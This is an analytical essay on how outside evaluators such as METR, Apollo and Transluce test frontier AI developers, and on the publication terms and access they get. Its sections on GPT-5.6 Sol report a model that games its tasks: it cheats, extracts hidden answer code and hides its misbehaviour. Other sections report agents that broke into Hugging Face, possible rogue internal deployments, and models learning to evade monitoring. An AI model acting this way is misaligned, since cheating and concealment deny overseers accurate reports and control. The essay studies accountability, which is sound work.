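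OpenAI said it prefers testers who have worked with it over many launches because they already know its systems. That is a good reason, since a new tester might well find less. But the preference also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, much as New York's yearly audits give auditors a reason to please their clients.

### Who could stop a report

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions behind the evaluation. A similar list that METR later gave Anthropic included a question about whether the developer had trained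 the model in a way that would hide a dangerous capability, which an outsider can't find out by sending the model questions. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results, so that confidence depended partly on what OpenAI told it.

The GPT-5 report included a "Note on independence" about OpenAI's review of the text before publication. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that the cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

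METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November carried the same kind of note. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". A lawyer can check a text for trade secrets, but it is less obvious why a communications department would need to approve it.

METR (2026) gave the fullest account of these terms in its June 26 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. METR could also publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had "the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

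The Northeastern team had a signed contract that put similar limits on pymetrics's review, whereas METR had only an understanding with OpenAI. The difference would matter only if METR found something that OpenAI badly wanted to keep secret, which is also when the public would most need the report.

METR disclosed in the appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had an explicit veto over publication when METR reviewed two of the company's risk assessments in early 2026. Anthropic had METR reword one minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

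Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was doing the review. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Secret evaluations lack that protection, and METR usually keeps its work on unreleased models secret. In a post on confidentiality, METR explained that only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and that they use codenames. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic ever blocked a METR report, but under these terms outsiders might not have found out.

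### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes got less than a week, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

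Evaluators' own statements confirm that their time was short. METR got access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR wrote in April that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and "only" with simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). This doesn't prove that testing time was shrinking. TechCrunch, which first ran the story, later clarified that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for its predecessor o1, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

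Rushed testing tends to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Testers have to experiment with prompts, tools and scaffolds to get the best performance out of a new model. If they stop early, a low score may mean only that they hadn't yet learned to use the model well. METR, for example, expected that o3 and o4-mini could score higher with more effort.

By mid-2026, some evaluators had much better access. The four private firms that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 started on June 3, more than a month before the date of the system card. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer, along with its classifiers' labels in real time, neither of which a real attacker would see. UK AISI got similar access and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. METR had the final model, a version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the raw chain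 of thought (the text in which the model reasons before answering).

UK AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the two older models it used for comparison, so OpenAI warned readers to be cautious about comparisons based on the reasoning.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. The money this saves probably matters less than the access, since METR can't get a developer's unreleased models anywhere else. An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose the chance to test a developer's models if the developer stops inviting it.

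The clearest documented funding problem involved a benchmark, not a pre-release test of one model. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI then announced a record score on it for o3. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

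Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that besides providing funding, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Even if OpenAI never trained a model on the problems, it could use them during development to compare versions of a model and see which methods helped, an advantage its competitors lacked. Readers who took FrontierMath for a neutral test had no reason to suspect this when they saw the o3 score.

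Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI barred it from naming the company in public without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many of them did not know. In its reply, Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them. It said it had approached several funders because such benchmarks are expensive, and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start.

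Epoch AI also planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions, to check whether a model did as well on these as on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The set was still unfinished when Epoch AI published its reply, after the o3 announcement. OpenAI could still have had mathematicians solve the problems, though this would have been slow and costly.

### Reviewing the developer's own argument

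METR's reviews for Anthropic differed from its tests of OpenAI's models. Anthropic wrote a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR judged whether the evidence supported that claim. So Anthropic set the question and supplied most of the evidence, as HireVue did for Landers. METR added its own earlier measurements of the models.

The first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed the ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or secretly running copies of itself. The reviews did not cover helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR could dispute the framing, whereas the Northeastern team had agreed in advance not to question pymetrics's standard of fairness. METR examined whether the list was sufficient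 and decided that it was.

In the third review, METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development. METR replied that ruling out full automation was not enough, because an AI could run and analyse all the experiments while people only set the direction, and this might speed up AI progress enough to cause the same dangers.

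Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

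The survey had other problems. Anthropic told employees in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It later wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

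METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was "inadequate" and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and because the public had used the model for months without any reports of it automating a major field of research. That reasoning is sound, but METR could use it only because the model was already out, and a review that depends on experience after release cannot help a developer decide whether to release. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) likewise said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks.

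The scope of METR's review also excluded the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed "the risk report" could easily have assumed that METR had assessed them.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had a wider scope, covering the models that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) used internally, including unreleased ones. Tests tied to a launch can miss the risks of internal use, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. METR had access to the most capable internal models and to private information about their use. According to METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026*, it found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The developers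 would probably not have chosen to publicize that finding, but METR still needed each company's consent. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

### METR's report and OpenAI's summary

METR published its own report on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI summarised that report in the system card, so the two can be compared, as was done earlier for HireVue.

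METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

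| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which show where a strong model starts to fail. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

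The next table compares the rest of METR's report with OpenAI's one-paragraph summary.

| Subject | Full report | Summary in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cheating | more than any public model tested with the same setup | "unusually high" |
| Time horizon | three figures, none robust | not robust; no figures |
| Reason for cheating | the model's tendencies, and possibly the wording of prompts and tasks | OpenAI's view: better instruction following and training for persistence |
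| Hiding misbehaviour | among the model's "overt undesirable propensities" | not mentioned |
| Fully automated AI research | model would not enable it, based on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | model would not enable it, based on OpenAI's evaluation results and incident reports |
| OpenAI's safety practices | praise for monitoring its models and sharing incidents | not mentioned |
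| Future models | less visible misbehaviour might mean better hiding | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's right to block conclusions | disclosed | not mentioned |

The summary is fair. OpenAI labelled it as its own, linked to the full report and included the most awkward result, that METR could not measure the model reliably because it cheated so much. OpenAI also left out METR's praise, which a company trying to look good would have kept. The summary omits the model's habit of hiding cheating, but this appears a page later, in the account of UK AISI's tests.

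OpenAI's summary has two small faults. First, it includes OpenAI's own explanation for the cheating in the middle. The words "We believe" mark it as OpenAI's opinion, but a hurried reader could attribute it to METR. Second, OpenAI wrote that METR had considered incident reports in judging that the model could not automate AI research. METR based that judgement on benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and discussed the incidents separately as evidence about the model's behaviour.

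After its own measurement failed, METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so its main conclusion about the model's capabilities depended on the developer's tests.

OpenAI was less forthcoming at the front of the system card. Its introduction lists "the six most important things to know", including that its safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release" and that external testers had looked for gaps. UK AISI's findings don't appear until page 77. In every round of testing, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, meaning ones that work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for printing all of this, but someone who read only the introduction would get a more favorable impression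 than someone who read the whole document.

### What evaluators achieved with limited access

The best argument for these arrangements is that they uncovered real problems, some of which the developer had missed. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic how much it had trained its Claude Opus 4 models on the content of their reasoning. This matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic first said the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might be wrong and revised parts of its risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

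METR had no access to the training system and could not have discovered this by itself. It got the correction by asking a precise question and then asking again. It also tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Drafts also improved before publication. An earlier version of the same review contained six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version contained three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime. Readers of that review could not see every objection that METR had dropped. For the 2026 reviews, METR published both versions, listed the differences and told readers to use the original, so anyone could see what Anthropic had originally got wrong. Landers's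 readers had no such record of the changes to his draft.

Evaluators also argue that developers will share more with outsiders they trust to keep secrets. METR called the GPT-5.6 evaluation "an excellent step forward" and said it was useful to try out methods before adding "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". This position is reasonable for an experiment but harder to defend if developers and the public start to treat the experiment as the safeguard. For instance, Anthropic presented METR's 2025 work as "an independent review", while METR explained the publication terms in an appendix.

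METR also acknowledged a problem that better terms for this kind of test would not have solved. It worried that continued training might teach models to evade their developer's monitoring instead of behaving better, so a later model could look safer than GPT-5.6 Sol while being more dangerous. METR wrote that an evaluator who sees only the model shortly before release cannot tell whether it behaves better or has learned to evade monitoring, because telling the difference "requires deep access to internal systems".

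## Evaluators placed inside the developers, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. By mid-September the heads of several developers were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

The break-in exposed a weakness in testing a model only just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that a model can do serious harm inside a company before its release, and that much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and restricts its models. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded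 evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but METR had made a similar point in June in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the companies promised

In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

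Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on September 12. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding outside evaluators.

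The term "employee-like" doesn't specify which files the evaluators can open. A researcher who trains models and a lawyer who drafts contracts are both employees, but they have access to very different files. The term also doesn't specify how long the evaluators stay, whom they may talk to or what they may publish.

Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, argued in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) that working inside a company helps with security as well as access, because evaluators can examine sensitive material under stronger controls. They recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter, covering at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

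### The White House Accord

On September 29, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

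Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's pledge on evaluators as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". If that description is complete, the companies promised much less in the accord than Amodei and Altman had two weeks earlier. A developer could keep such a pledge by inviting an evaluator to test a nearly finished model for a week, as several developers already did. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI had to say which promise it was keeping.

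Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The article's headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain from a rule that required accreditation. The question is still fair, because New York City also requires independent auditors without keeping a list of approved ones, and the audits there have varied widely in quality.

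### Five minimum conditions

Before the accord, on September 18, a group of more than 100 researchers, evaluators and others had published a stricter standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions, which they called a minimum:

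- **Independence.** The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- **Several views.** The developer admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
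- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact for a limited time only, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- **No retaliation.** Evaluators have protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and funding they can rely on even if they reach them.
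- **Access.** Evaluators get what the company gives its own senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

The access condition settles which employee the evaluators should resemble. The transparency condition would have changed the dispute over HireVue in 2021, when ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment on her own audit. Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the letter, refused then to let companies review her audits before publication. The letter is more lenient on this point than she was, because it allows a company to see a report early and remove some things from it.

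The signatories wanted developers to pick independent organisations as evaluators, but the letter leaves the choice to the developers.

Some of the signatories also had a personal stake because they worked for evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, and staff members of METR and SecureBio all signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce and METR were working under agreements that did not fully meet the conditions.

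### Accenture, a customer and an evaluator

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead the work. It would test models for dangerous behaviour, assess their alignment and try to break their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

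Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would also pay for the evaluations directly, though it said that pooled or government money would be better. On any ordinary reading, Accenture has "other significant commercial business" with Anthropic, which the letter published that day ruled out.

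Anthropic published a looser definition of independence in October, under which an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass the financial part. It is a very large company that pays Anthropic as a customer, so losing the relationship would not ruin it. The operational part is harder to judge, because a firm that writes a lot of its software with Claude Code depends on Anthropic to some extent.

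A big customer has good reasons to look for faults in a product it relies on, and Anthropic argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help. But a customer can be content to have a fault fixed quietly. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and a harsh public report on Claude could be awkward for clients that use it. That business was public from the start, but it is a closer connection than the one between HireVue and Richard Landers, whose research fellowship came eleven months after he finished his audit.

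### METR at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what Amodei promised. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the fullest account of the terms other than Anthropic's own. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as the people who assess risks for Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the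 right to block them.

Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it and METR defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In early 2026, Anthropic had a veto over METR's reviews of its risk reports.

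In October, Anthropic named two other evaluators, Accenture and SecureBio, and said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore meets the condition about admitting several organisations, at least nominally.

### METR's first two reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about models the company had in July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

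METR had disputed Anthropic's reasoning on this subject earlier in the year, when it had much less information. This time it had a private version of the risk report and extensive other data.

The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR, this finding led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Within three weeks of the October announcement, METR had therefore published two conclusions that a cautious developer might well have preferred to keep quiet.

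METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed description of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

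The Northeastern team's report on pymetrics also had material removed, in its case the account of model training, but readers could still follow how the auditors reached their verdict. METR's readers mostly have to trust its judgement. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but would need the same access to check.

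Anthropic also had more power to redact the two reports than its October announcement suggested. METR wrote in both that Anthropic could remove "any non-public information", which is much broader than the few predefined categories in the announcement. METR may have done this work under an earlier agreement, or the narrow categories may apply only to later reports.

Gyges had argued against the whole idea in September, before any of these terms were public, saying that METR was too small to check Anthropic and too close to it socially. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant who lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

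METR's November disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, though two reports are too few to be sure. The reports also don't address Gyges's other objection. He pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banking fails here, because a bank can't end its supervisor's access after a bad report.

### What OpenAI asked of evaluators before

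OpenAI started with much more restrictive terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with the organisations that tested its models before release. These evaluators had to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". The contracts also classed their own terms as confidential, so by default an evaluator could not tell the public what it had agreed to. Anything an evaluator produced by testing an unreleased model was confidential too. OpenAI offered all its evaluators payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined it.

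On September 22, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessment, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each case contains specific, testable claims, the assumptions behind them, and the risks that remain. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions in the case, and whether training had rewarded the model for deception.

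This is a better starting point than the one HireVue gave Landers, who began with whatever the company "deemed relevant to the audit". An assessor can show that a precise claim is false. But OpenAI still writes the claims, so an assessor who only checks them may miss a risk that OpenAI didn't think to make a claim about. OpenAI said it wanted assessors to identify such risks too.

The company also wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions. The Northeastern team had given pymetrics both.

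### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, model versions saved during training, and conversations with the staff responsible. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

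In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research described its plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They would look for subversion, in which a model secretly undermines the measures that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo would test four claims: that training had not encouraged subversion, that tough tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that it would show in the model's reasoning. Apollo expected to publish two reports.

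**METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run and set METR's access, and METR would decide what to investigate within those limits. METR had also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in October, and the two had provisionally agreed on another review.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, got six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive or manipulate people, or cheat to earn rewards in training.

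**Goodfire** differs from the other evaluators. Its researchers study how a model works internally, and they report mainly to OpenAI's own staff, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", and the description he quotes supports him. A critic had likewise called ORCAA's work for HireVue "a consulting gig". Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but the two companies are not at arm's length, since one nearly bought the other.

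### What the assessors may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of any of these agreements. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

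Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request that Transluce remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one.

That second restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators in a company. Outsiders can already test released models, within limits. The reason for wanting embedded evaluators after the Hugging Face incident was the models that companies use only internally. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it can't tell the public.

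Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. This comes close to the unfiltered contact with a board that the open letter called for. Neither of HireVue's auditors described a similar arrangement.

Apollo's terms include an unusual rule about what it can publish from conversations. To take an invented example, suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the fact, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

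The rule is sensible because people at lunch get things wrong, and a company should be able to correct them. Formal answers can also be wrong, and in 2025 METR found that one from Anthropic needed correcting. But the rule works badly for remarks that are true, embarrassing and hard to prove from documents, and interviews are most useful for those remarks.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely. NPR reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement might deter employees from raising safety concerns with Apollo.

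OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain what effect the redactions had. It calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. This is a large change from the 2025 contracts, whose terms were themselves secret.

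OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and for cooling-off periods, which may limit later arrangements like Landers's fellowship.

### The two companies compared

The table sets Anthropic's arrangements beside OpenAI's. Where the terms differ between evaluators, it names the one concerned.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of Transluce's team |
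| Who pays | Anthropic pays for Accenture's work; METR takes no fees | METR and Transluce take no fees; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Scope | METR: the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | a separate task for each organisation, such as one training run or one set of tests |
| Length | METR: ongoing | Apollo: four months; Transluce: six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 |
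| Access | METR: roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | selected models, records and staff |
| Editorial control | METR writes the report; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Apollo and Transluce write their reports; OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Disclosure of terms | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it agrees with them | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits and how these affected their conclusions |

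Neither company meets all the conditions in the open letter. Anthropic comes closer on access, but Accenture fails the test of independence, and Anthropic could redact the November reports for reasons the letter does not allow. OpenAI's pilots fall well short on access and are far from the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommended.

Both companies do much better on disclosure than HireVue, whose terms with ORCAA never became public. Apollo, METR and Transluce have each described their restrictions in their own words. They have also named the work carefully. OpenAI's title refers to "embedded assessments", while Apollo announced only a pilot "towards" them.

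### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the programme did not meet Altman's commitment of September 12. He welcomed the choice of organisations and the questions they would investigate, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. But the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, and he took this as a sign that it was retreating from that pledge.

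Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

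OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

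Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but deep access to some tools is not what Altman promised. Transluce, which had no obvious reason to play down its own project, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI can fairly say that a first phase need not be the last, and its agreement with Transluce does anticipate broader access in 2027. The accord is a weak defence because it seems to require so little.

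The absence of standards is only a partial excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Apollo Research had published its own on September 30, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

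By early December Apollo said this had begun to happen. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to test claims about training, evaluations and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive result.

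Apollo went ahead with the pilot even though it had said that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. This is understandable, because if the most demanding evaluators turn down limited access, a developer can offer the work to less demanding ones. Alex Engler feared the same would happen in the market for hiring audits. By accepting, Apollo was able to work inside OpenAI and kept the right to complain publicly during the work. So far, the public has learned more about OpenAI's terms than about its models from Apollo's complaint.

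### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is public about the other large developers. Hassabis, Musk and Nadella supported embedded evaluators in September, and Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord. Those statements of intent include none of the details about named evaluators, access and redactions that make it possible to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

Google and Meta had at least given METR internal access before the pledges, as had Anthropic and OpenAI, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular product, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically without waiting for a launch. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

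Microsoft and xAI were not among the four. Nobody has accused either of breaking a promise as specific as Altman's, but outsiders also know much less about what an evaluator could see there. OpenAI has attracted most of the criticism partly because it and its assessors published enough detail for people to check, as happened to HireVue in 2021.

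## What frontier evaluators face that hiring auditors did not

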